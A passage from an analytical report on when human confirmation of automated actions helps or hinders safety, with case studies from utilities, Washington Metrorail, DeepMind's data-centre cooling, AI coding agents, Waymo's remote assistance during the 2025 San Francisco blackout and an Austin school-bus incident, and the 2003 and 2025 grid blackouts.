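CenterPoint Energy's later statements support the same conclusion but don't prove it. After Hurricane Beryl cut off much of Houston in July 2024, the company announced that it would build a "self-healing system" before the 2025 hurricane season by installing 350 more of its remotely controlled switches and 4,500 "trip savers", smaller devices that work automatically on side branches. CenterPoint Energy's *Our Path to Becoming the Most Resilient Coastal Grid in the Country* promises devices capable of self-healing on every line that supplies most of its customers. In *Direct Testimony of Deryl Tumlinson*, the company's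 vice president for distribution operations told Texas regulators that automation had saved about 665 million customer minutes in the storms of 2024. That averages nearly four hours for each of its 2.8 million customers. He asked for another $107.8 million for restoration switches in 2026–2028, and the company expects those switches to save 97 million minutes.

The testimony says that the devices "may be operated automatically or remotely", which would be true whether or not an operator validates each switching plan. The 665 million minutes do not settle the question either, because they combine the switches with the trip savers, which never needed an operator's approval. A regulator would have to ask CenterPoint directly whether it still requires that approval, and it would be worth asking before approving the money.

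A utility has little outside help in deciding whether it is ready to run FLISR without human approval. Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organisation, says in T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) that no standard performance tests for FLISR exist, though his institute is developing some. He adds that FLISR once dealt with feeders powered only by the substation, but solar panels and batteries now feed in power along the line, which makes it much more complicated to find faults and restore supply. A utility that removed approval after years of good plans may therefore find that its software is now wrong more often.

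Use of the software is growing regardless. National Grid had FLISR on lines serving about 9 percent of its New York customers in March 2025, up from 6.4 percent a year earlier. It aims to reach 60 percent.

### Pacific Gas and Electric puts a person back on the line

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, spent $194 million installing fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software on about 30 percent of its circuits. According to T&D World, a study sponsored by the Department of Energy credits the software with avoiding 391 million customer minutes of outage, worth $828.8 million. That is about $2.12 a minute, twice the value assumed earlier in weighing an outage against a death.

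In the summer of 2021, after its lines had started a series of catastrophic fires, PG&E began changing the protection settings on lines in fire-prone areas. The new settings trip a line within about a tenth of a second of a suspected fault, including faults too slight to have tripped it before. The line then stays off until a crew has patrolled it. This patrol is the most demanding form of confirmation described in this section, because the evidence comes from outside the control room.

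Customers disliked the settings. By late October 2021 they had caused more than 500 outages affecting about 560,000 customers, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's president wrote to the company demanding better communication and shorter outages. A squirrel or branch touching a line, which would once have caused a flicker, now cut power to a valley for hours. Many of the people affected depended on electric pumps for their well water, and some depended on medical equipment.

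PG&E responded mainly by making the patrols quicker. It stationed crews closer to the lines, used helicopters for some inspections, and added fault indicators and switches so that crews had less line to search and fewer customers lost power with each trip. It also adjusted the settings to avoid some unnecessary trips. It did not go back to re-energising these lines automatically during fire season. PG&E reported that ignitions on the protected lines in 2022 were about two-thirds below the 2018–2020 average. Most of that reduction presumably came from the fast tripping, because a line that shuts off in a tenth of a second releases little energy. It is much harder to know how many fires the patrols prevented, because ignition counts don't include fires that crews prevented by finding and removing a broken branch.

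A rough calculation suggests why the company kept the patrols. Those early outages affected about 1,100 customers each, so a three-hour patrol adds around 200,000 customer minutes. At the rate above, that costs $420,000, though this figure is probably too high for rural homes. A fire that destroys a town can cost well over a billion dollars, so the patrol would pay for itself if it prevented one such fire in every 2,400 outages. Nobody can measure a chance that small from a few years of data, so the decision depends on judgement about the danger from broken wires and dry grass. Shortening the patrol was a better answer to the complaints than abolishing it, because each hour saved cuts the cost by a third, and a crew that still sees the whole line should catch as much as before.

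### Train doors in Washington

Washington's Metrorail offers the most detailed public record in transport, because an independent regulator publishes its investigations. The trains' door controls are conventional automation. Metrorail once had automatic doors but abandoned them, along with automatic driving, over what METRO Magazine's *DC Metro begins testing automatic doors on passenger trains* (2019) describes as reliability problems and overriding safety priorities. For years after that, operators had to look out of the window to check which side the platform was on, then press a button to open the doors. This was manual operation, since no machine proposed anything, but the operator's check served as a confirmation because no doors opened until a person had decided that it was safe.

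Metrorail said it brought the automation back to save time and improve safety. With automatic doors, signals on the platform tell the train which side to open, and the doors open within three to five seconds of stopping. Mass Transit's *WMATA's Red Line doors to fully operate in Auto Door mode* put the saving at 10 to 15 seconds a stop, but its later *WMATA operating auto doors on all Metrorail lines* put it at "up to 10 seconds". At the later figure, a passenger who travels ten stops saves less than two minutes, though a train that makes several trips a day saves considerably more. Automatic doors are meant to be safer because an operator who presses the wrong button opens the doors above an electrified track. A Metrorail executive told METRO Magazine that the system "eliminates human error from the process of operating our train doors".

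The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission had to concur before Metrorail could use automatic door opening in passenger service. Metrorail first wrote a concept of operations, tested the system and analyzed the data, reviewed its procedures, and trained and certified the Red Line's operators, according to the commission's *WMSC Meeting Minutes* (2024). Automatic opening went into full use on the Red Line in December 2023 and on the other lines in the summer of 2024.

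Metrorail kept one manual step, which is closing the doors. Operators do this after checking by eye that it is safe, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operations* (2024). This division of work is sensible because a signal can identify which side the platform is on but cannot detect a child's coat caught between the doors.

The number of door errors nevertheless went up:

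| Year | Door errors | All reported safety events | Automatic doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | 859 | One line, from late in the year |
| 2024 | 25 | 1,071 | All lines by summer |
| 2025 | 37 | 2,782 | All lines |

The errors include doors opened on the wrong side and doors opened with part of the train beyond the platform. Chance could explain the rise from 16 to 25, but is unlikely to explain the rise from 16 to 37. There is also no sign that the rise came from the railway reporting every kind of mistake more fully. The total number of events more than doubled in 2025, but 1,904 of them were station overruns and only 878 were of other kinds, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026).

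The errors are rare relative to the number of openings. Metrorail counted 1.3 million automatic openings on the Red Line alone in about seven months. At that pace, 37 errors a year across the whole system is fewer than 17 per million openings, even counting only Red Line openings. Errors rose by 15, from 12 the previous year to 27 in the first eight months of 2025. WTOP's *Metro watchdog group concerned over rise in Metrorail door incidents* gave the increase as 12, which was the previous year's count.

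The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operations* (2025) covers four cases from late 2024 in which the wrong doors opened on trains that were supposed to be using automatic doors. In each case a person, not the automation, opened them by pressing the button.

At Rockville the train stopped in the right place and the doors opened correctly, except on one car whose doors were out of use. The disabled car set off an alarm, which the operator did not know would happen. The operator became confused and opened the doors on the other side for about 12 seconds. At Pentagon an operator who had slept three and a half hours in the previous 24 hit the wrong-side button while swinging a hand. At Franconia-Springfield an operator who thought the eight-car train had six cars stopped short, then opened the doors by hand without asking for the required permission.

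The fourth case, at Bethesda, began with broken escalators. Controllers told trains to skip the station but asked the first train to pick up anyone waiting. Its operator stopped beside a small group of passengers, 331 feet short of the proper mark, and let them in through a single door. Then a supervisor stepped off through another door without telling the operator. The operator thought the supervisor might be stuck and reopened all the doors while four cars were still outside the platform.

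Automation handled the ordinary stops, and operators handled the unusual ones, such as when a car was disabled, a train was in the wrong place or a station was closed. The old buttons also still worked. An operator who opens doors by hand a few times a month may well be worse at it than one who does so at every stop. The commission does not test this idea and blames distraction, broken rules and fatigue, but both explanations could be true.

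Metrorail responded by strengthening the human check. Controllers began hourly radio announcements reminding operators to use the automatic mode, and to "point and call" when they had to open doors manually, which means pointing at the platform and saying aloud what they see. People tend to stop noticing such reminders. Since the train already receives platform signals showing which side is safe, the equipment could require a second, deliberate action before opening the doors on the other side. This would prevent a swinging hand from opening them by itself, while still letting operators use them in an evacuation.

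The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Improper Door Operation Events presented at August 6 2024 Meeting* (2024) also lists "a rush to prioritize service", including stopping trains short, among the factors behind errors. In one of the 2023 cases, before that line had automatic doors, the operator was behind schedule, stopped about 30 feet early and opened the doors with the rear of the train off the platform. Automatic doors open only when the train is in position, so they should prevent this mistake unless the operator presses the button.

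### Automatic driving, and a stricter rule for live rails

The commission was less willing to let Metrorail extend automatic driving, which had returned on the Red Line in December 2024. In April 2025 it blocked the extension to other lines because trains were overshooting stations too often, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025). An overrun leaves some doors beyond the platform, where passengers cannot use them. A month later the commission approved automatic driving on the Green and Yellow lines, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), and by June the whole system was using it.

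The year's 1,904 overruns amount to about five a day. The annual total combines overruns under automatic and manual driving, so it cannot show whether the commission's concern was justified or whether Metrorail fixed the problem. The most useful addition to the commission's next report would be the number of overruns per thousand stops in each mode. These figures would also be relevant to the doors, since a train stopping in the wrong place is one of the situations in which a person takes back control of them.

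While Metrorail was automating door operation and driving, it made one human confirmation harder to bypass. In 2022 the commission had issued an order because the way Metrorail restored power to the third rail had put workers at risk of serious injury or death. As part of the remedy, the person in charge of a track crew now carries a handheld device that generates unique codes. The control centre needs these codes to restore power, and they tie the restoration to the exact location. The commission closed the case in 2025, satisfied that Metrorail had done what it promised, but it has not published a count of improper restorations before and after the change.

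Someone in an office who believes that the track is clear can press an ordinary approval button. This arrangement instead gives the approval to the person who would be standing next to the live rail if the approval were wrong. It also delays trains very little, because most such work takes place at night. A power company could use the same method for line crews, and it would protect them much better than having an operator review a switching plan on a screen.

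### A warning first, the lane closure afterwards

On England's "smart" motorways without a permanent hard shoulder, a car that breaks down may stop in a live lane. National Highways, which runs the country's motorways, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles and alert a control room, typically within about 20 seconds. At first, an operator had to find the vehicle on a camera before drivers got any warning. The company then connected the radar to the electronic signs, so that a detection can bring up "report of obstruction" automatically. The operator still checks the camera before lowering the speed limit or closing the lane with a red X.

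A busy motorway lane might carry 1,200 vehicles an hour, or 20 a minute. If an operator needs a minute to find a broken-down car on camera, about 20 vehicles approach it in that lane without a warning. When the operator is already dealing with another breakdown, the number could be several times higher.

The division reflects how much harm a mistake could do. A false "report of obstruction" makes drivers look ahead and perhaps slow down, whereas a false red X pushes a lane of fast traffic into the next one. Drivers who repeatedly see lanes closed for nothing may also start to ignore the red X, which protects people stranded in the lane. The warning also loses its value if it is wrong too often, so the radar's accuracy matters. In 2022 the Office of Rail and Road, which monitors National Highways, found that the radar was not meeting its performance requirements, and the company had to improve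 it.

To measure the effect of the automatic message, National Highways would have to compare collisions with stopped vehicles, or at least approach speeds, before and after it connected the signs, on stretches where the radar did not change. The radar's detection figures do not measure that effect. Without such a comparison, the case for the automatic warning rests on the arithmetic above, which is fairly persuasive because a false message does so little harm.

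### Sewers and treatment works

It is hard to find a water system with published results for both operator approval and automatic action. South Bend, Indiana, is probably the best-known American city with an automated sewer. It has pipes that carry sewage and rainwater together and spill into the river when a storm fills them. Starting in 2008, the city installed sensors throughout the network, and then valves that computers adjust during storms to use spare room in the pipes. The city reports that overflow volume fell by more than 70 percent.

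The large reduction in spills doesn't show the effect of removing human approval, because no operator had been reviewing a computer's proposals before the change. Water ran over fixed barriers whenever it rose high enough. The sensors also helped crews find blockages, which would have reduced spills under any kind of control. Rainfall varies so much between years that even a proper comparison would need several years with approval and several without.

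The gap may have a more basic cause. Water companies automated much of their routine control, such as starting a pump when a tank is low, long before software could draw up a plan for a person to approve. Many of these systems went directly from manual operation to fixed rules, so they never had a confirmation step to remove. Where regulators require a person, as in the Ten States Standards' ban on automatic restarts, companies cannot lawfully remove the step to compare results before and after.

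### Learned models in control

Google moved the cooling of its data centres from operator approval to direct control by machine learning. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built neural networks that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which operators then checked and applied. Operators found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out and supervise. *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling itself. Every five minutes the new system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the one that should use least without breaking a safety limit.

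DeepMind replaced the operator's approval with several automatic checks. The system estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. It tests the rest against safety limits the operators set, and the data centre's conventional controls check them again before anything changes. DeepMind also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, which reduced the savings. Operators can leave AI control at any moment, and the conventional rules then take over. In this report's terms, the company moved from consent to override, with a fallback that does not depend on anyone's reactions.

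Direct control saved about 12 percent of energy at first and around 30 percent after some months, as the model learned from more data. The earlier system, with people applying its settings, had cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent in its trial. Removing the operator clearly saved operators time, but these figures are no evidence that it also saved energy. They don't prove that approval worked better either, because they come from different sites and conditions.

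Removing the confirmation step is also less risky for cooling than for grid switching, where an error could energise a line while someone is working on it. A poor cooling setting wastes power or warms some servers, the next correction comes within five minutes, and Google bears most of the loss itself.

Utilities appear to have been slower to remove confirmation. As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a grid company letting a learned model operate its switches without approval. At least one water company may come closer. K-water, South Korea's state water company, says AI autonomously runs its treatment plant at Hwaseong, near Seoul, including the dosing of chemicals. The benefits it claims are lower costs and less work for staff. To compare the plant with one that kept approval, an outsider would also need to know which actions still wait for an operator,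 how often staff step in, and how often the water comes close to its quality limits under each arrangement.

Programmers who use AI coding agents have left a much larger record of people giving up approval. These agents write software and run commands, and many ask before each step by default. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own agent, Claude Code, found that new users let it proceed without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, rather than simply to have stopped paying attention. The figures do not show whether they caught as many mistakes as before,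 and people who kept using the agent may have trusted it more from the start. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of a file, so their habits are a poor guide for a control room, where some actions cannot be undone. Still, the pattern suggests that utilities should expect operators who approve hundreds of good plans to ask for the automatic mode themselves.

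## Waymo's remote confirmation checks in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has nobody on board its driverless taxis to approve their next move, so the cars send some questions to staff in distant offices. Because the cars use machine learning, Waymo's experience provides one of the few public records of people confirming what a learned system does in everyday traffic. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars sent so many questions that the answers came late. Three weeks later, a staff member gave a car in Austin the wrong answer.

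### How a car asks for help

Waymo's remote assistance agents get involved only when the driving software sends a question, such as whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its signals on. They do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the software can use or reject the agent's answer.

The one exception is Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

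Whether Waymo's cars need a person's consent depends on what they do if nobody answers their requests. Particle News, summarising a letter from Waymo to the US Senate, reports that the software resolves most requests by itself before a person responds, so in those cases the car needs no approval. If the software cannot resolve the question, the car may stay where it is until an agent replies, which means that in practice it needs the agent's consent to move.

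Where the car waits also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wrote that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited for help. If they kept moving safely or reached a safe stopping place, he would accept Waymo's claim to "level 4" automation, which needs no human driver as a backup. If they paused in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thought "level 3", which does need one, was arguably the better label.

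### What Waymo has disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Waymo published its main figures that month:

| Measure | Waymo's figure, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents on duty worldwide at any time | About 70 |
| Vehicles | 3,000 |
| Rides per week | More than 400,000 |
| Miles per week | More than 4 million |
| Median one-way network delay, US centres | About 150 milliseconds |
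| Median one-way network delay, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds |

There are about 43 vehicles for each agent. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

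The fleet has probably grown since. Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in June 2026 (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026). By November the company was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). If it still had 70 agents on duty, they had about 1.4 minutes per ride.

Network delay is the time a signal takes to travel, not the time a car waits for an answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the longer delay from the Philippines and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's agents answer questions rather than drive the cars, and a quarter of a second hardly matters to a stationary car if its question then waits minutes in a queue. The time from question to answer, including the slowest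 cases, would be much more informative. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power failed at 1:09 p.m. on a Saturday, after a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation. The outage peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. The company eventually suspended service, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots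 in groups. It resumed service on Sunday.

Waymo data presented at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 showed 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. That is an average of about two long stops per car. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

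SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo also blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests from its cars, so the overloaded confirmation step also made it harder for the city to get stalled cars moved.

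Waymo's account differs from the city's in three main ways:

- **Timing.** Waymo told the hearing that its cars coped well at first and that requests built up towards evening. The head of the city's emergency department said that problems with the cars began almost immediately.
- **Coordination.** In December a Waymo spokesperson said the company had "closely coordinated" with the city throughout the outage. The city described long waits on the hotline, and the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself. In March Waymo accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps.
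- **Emergency vehicles.** Waymo's December post does not mention any that its cars had blocked. In January the company acknowledged "a small number of instances" to state regulators, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

A minute-by-minute log would settle the disagreement about timing, but in January Waymo withheld the timeline and the number of stalled cars as trade secrets. In March it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

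A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. If 70 were on duty and each response took 30 seconds, they could handle 140 requests a minute. Even if all 800 cars had sent requests at once, the last would have waited less than six minutes. Such a burst could explain many of the shorter stops, but it is unlikely to explain why some cars stayed stopped until someone came to retrieve them. Waits could have been longer than this estimate, because agents also handled requests from the rest of the country and a chaotic junction may take much longer than 30 seconds to assess.

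Before Waymo had explained the backlog, Smith suggested that the company might also have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them mattered. If an agent answered the second car in a line first, that car still couldn't move until someone released the one in front.

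Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the queue, but the software also let cars wait in places where waiting did harm. More agents would make this less frequent but not eliminate it.

### What Waymo changed

In its December post, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining them "to match our current scale". It said it would send the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

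At the March hearing, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain said that in a regionwide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo therefore removed the need for the check in that situation instead of just making it faster. A car that meets a single dark signal on an ordinary day may still request confirmation.

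Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to ensure faster responses.

### A weaker safeguard or an unnecessary question

The change can be read as Waymo weakening a safeguard because it caused delay. The company had added the check out of caution and announced its revision three days after the check caused it embarrassment. "Scale" refers to the number of cars, not to how well they drive. Waymo published no evidence that the agents' answers had stopped preventing mistakes. If the software can usually resolve uncertain situations without an agent, the cars that waited longest may have been at the hardest junctions.

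The other reading is that Waymo dropped a confirmation check for a situation its cars could already handle. The cars had a rule for dark signals and had followed it thousands of times that day. A car may not be able to tell for certain whether a signal is dark or hidden by glare or a truck, but outage data can resolve that uncertainty.

Invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes a working signal for a dark one 1 time in 10,000. A signal that looks dark is then about as likely to be working as not, so there is good reason to request confirmation. In a district where 9 signals in 10 have lost power, the chance that an apparently dark signal is working falls to about 1 in 90,000, and an agent looking at the same video could hardly improve on the software's accuracy.

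But an outage map cannot show whether a police officer is waving a car forward or whether the driver on the left will give way. Police were directing traffic at some junctions that day. Waymo has not published the wording of its question about dark signals. The second reading is strong if the question was whether the signal was out. But if it was whether it was safe to go, Waymo has removed a judgement that outage data does not replace.

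Waymo could settle much of this from its logs by comparing each answer an agent gave at a dark signal with what the software would have done alone, and establishing which was right. If 3,000 answers included no useful correction, Waymo could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 prevented a mistake. It should also publish the rates of crashes, hard braking and failures to yield at dark signals, with and without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings can't be used to judge whether confirmation helps, because Waymo has not said how many of them an agent approved.

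Based on the public evidence, the change looks reasonable for a known regional outage, where waiting did obvious harm and the outage data removes one source of doubt. But nobody outside Waymo can check whether the change also made the crossings more dangerous.

### The school bus in Austin

The second case comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the road-safety regulator.

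At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding signs that order traffic to halt. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires, while three other cars passed the bus.

The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hit.

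The software had already taken the right action, and the agent's answer undid it. Waymo and the other companies later assured Markey that their software can reject bad advice, but Waymo's software did not reject it in this case. In his report, Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of network delay. These concerns are about the Philippine centres and don't apply to an agent in Michigan, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not explained what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

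The wording of the question may have contributed. The question was about a fact, but answering No also let the car proceed. An agent who saw "If you answer No, the car will pass this bus" might look more carefully.

Unlike this error, an earlier fault that made Waymo's cars pass school buses did not involve bad advice from an agent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to an August 2025 software release. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the agent's mistake.

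The update may not have solved the wider problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether it had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The NTSB's separate investigation was still open in September 2026 and had not yet determined the probable cause. Investigators should establish how many of the later incidents involved an agent, because a software update cannot by itself correct a person's wrong answer.

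### Remedies for late answers and wrong ones

In San Francisco, remote agents answered too late. Waymo could reduce the harm from such delays by adding agents, having cars ask fewer questions, sorting requests better, or having cars wait at the kerb. These changes would not directly prevent a wrong answer like the one in Austin. Preventing that would take a clearer view of the bus, a second opinion, or software that keeps the car stopped as long as its sensors detect what may be an extended stop arm.

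Some remedies for one problem would make the other worse. Faster answers would shorten the queue in a blackout but leave agents less time to notice a school bus's stop arm. Requiring two agents to agree on every answer would halve the number of questions they could handle. Requiring a second agent only for questions about school buses would reduce that number much less, though two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

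The two situations also need different rules for what a car does when no remote answer arrives. A car stopped for a school bus's stop arm is delayed by perhaps a minute, and the law requires it to wait, so it should stay stopped until there is strong evidence that it may go. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a waiting car can hold up an ambulance. If no answer arrives within a short time, it should proceed as at a four-way stop when the way is clear, or else pull over.

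Removing the remote agent would not be enough to make the school-bus case safe, because the software fault of autumn 2025 shows that a car can also abandon a correct stop on its own. Before it passes the bus, the car needs independent evidence that the stop arm is no longer out, whether the proposal to pass comes from an agent or from the car's own software.

### California's new rules

California adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They require remote assistants to be trained and certified and to hold a driving licence, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines.

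Since 1 July companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rule addresses the 53-minute wait on the hotline but does not cover questions from the cars. A company short of staff could meet the limit by moving agents from the cars' questions to the telephones, which would make the cars wait longer for answers.

Emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. That should help with cars that can still move, but a car stuck behind a stalled robotaxi cannot leave.

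The department can now restrict where and when a company operates, and how many cars it uses, without suspending its whole permit. In March 2026 there were still no federal standards for remote assistance. That month, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and announced that he was preparing a bill.

California's new rules require companies to report an "immobilization", which means a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives a remote agent's answer and drives on does not count. Of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout, companies would probably have had to report little more than the 63 that ended with someone retrieving the car. The committee's list of required reports also leaves out how often cars ask for help, how long they wait and how often agents give the wrong answer.

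## Accidents in which a human check came too late or was missing

Waymo kept secret the timeline of its cars' requests during the San Francisco blackout. Investigators of a major accident can usually get such records, so their reports give a better idea of how long people had to act and how they used the time. Six accidents involving conventional automation on power grids, a gas pipeline, a dam and a railway show what can happen when a human check comes late or is missing.

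In three of the accidents, in Ohio, Spain and California, people acted too late or not at all, but no automated action depended on their approval. They had to notice the problem, work out a response and operate the equipment themselves, which takes longer than approving or rejecting a proposed action. A confirmation step would probably have taken less time than they did.

### An hour to cut off part of Cleveland

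On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The two countries set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, whose final report in April 2004 traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy:

- **2:14 p.m.** The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stops working, and nobody there notices.
- **3:05 p.m.** A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips.
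- **3:32 p.m.** A second line does the same.
- **3:41 p.m.** A third line follows.
- **4:06 p.m.** A relay disconnects a fourth line, and the failure starts to spread far beyond Ohio.
- **4:13 p.m.** The cascade is largely over.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers to protect the grid. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that customers lost.

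The operators had an hour to act after the first trip and 24 minutes after the third. They shed no load because they did not know how serious the situation was. Their screens showed no alarms, and they failed to piece together the warnings they received by telephone. Of the five stages of a response, they had not yet reached diagnosis when time ran out, so quicker approval would not have helped.

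After the blackout, NERC told its regional councils to study automatic load shedding based on low voltage. A relay of this kind cuts off customers when the local voltage falls below a set level, whether or not anyone in the control room has noticed. It would have helped in Ohio only if it had been set to trigger at a voltage reached before 4:06. The task force also wanted operators who shed load under approved guidelines to be protected from lawsuits and retaliation, because an operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to save the rest of the grid faces thousands of angry customers and can't prove to them that a larger blackout would have happened.

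The same accident is also evidence against automation. The fourth line had no short circuit, but its relay disconnected it because the heavy current and low voltage resembled a distant fault. Over the next few minutes, other relays disconnected lines for the same reason. NERC later tightened the rules on how relays must behave when a line is only carrying a heavy load. The blackout therefore led to a push for more automatic load shedding and for relays that disconnect lines less readily.

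### Less than a minute in Spain

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and some regions were without it for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the first European blackout in which the voltage rose too high.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the mechanism through reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and any coil or capacitor connected to it. By convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A power line produces an amount proportional to the square of its voltage and consumes an amount proportional to the square of its current. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter while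 production hardly changes, so the lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils, to the grid. In Spain they connected them by hand. The reactors have to be close to where the voltage is too high, because reactive power cannot travel far without causing large voltage differences.

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70 percent of Spain's electricity that day, much of it in the south-west. Spanish rules kept these plants at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they consumed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage support, and few of them were in the south-west.

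About half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage across Iberia began to swing. Spanish operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and disconnected some of the shunt reactors. These measures stopped the swings. Bialek points out that they also raised the voltage, because spreading less power over more lines left each line lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's panel found that the voltage was still within its operating range then and that the measures followed a protocol agreed with France.

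The times below come from ENTSO-E and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the panel's findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First episode of swings |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second episode |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
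| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions trip, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Before the first plant tripped, large wind and solar plants had reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the reactive power they consumed had dropped with it. Each plant that tripped then stopped consuming reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next one.

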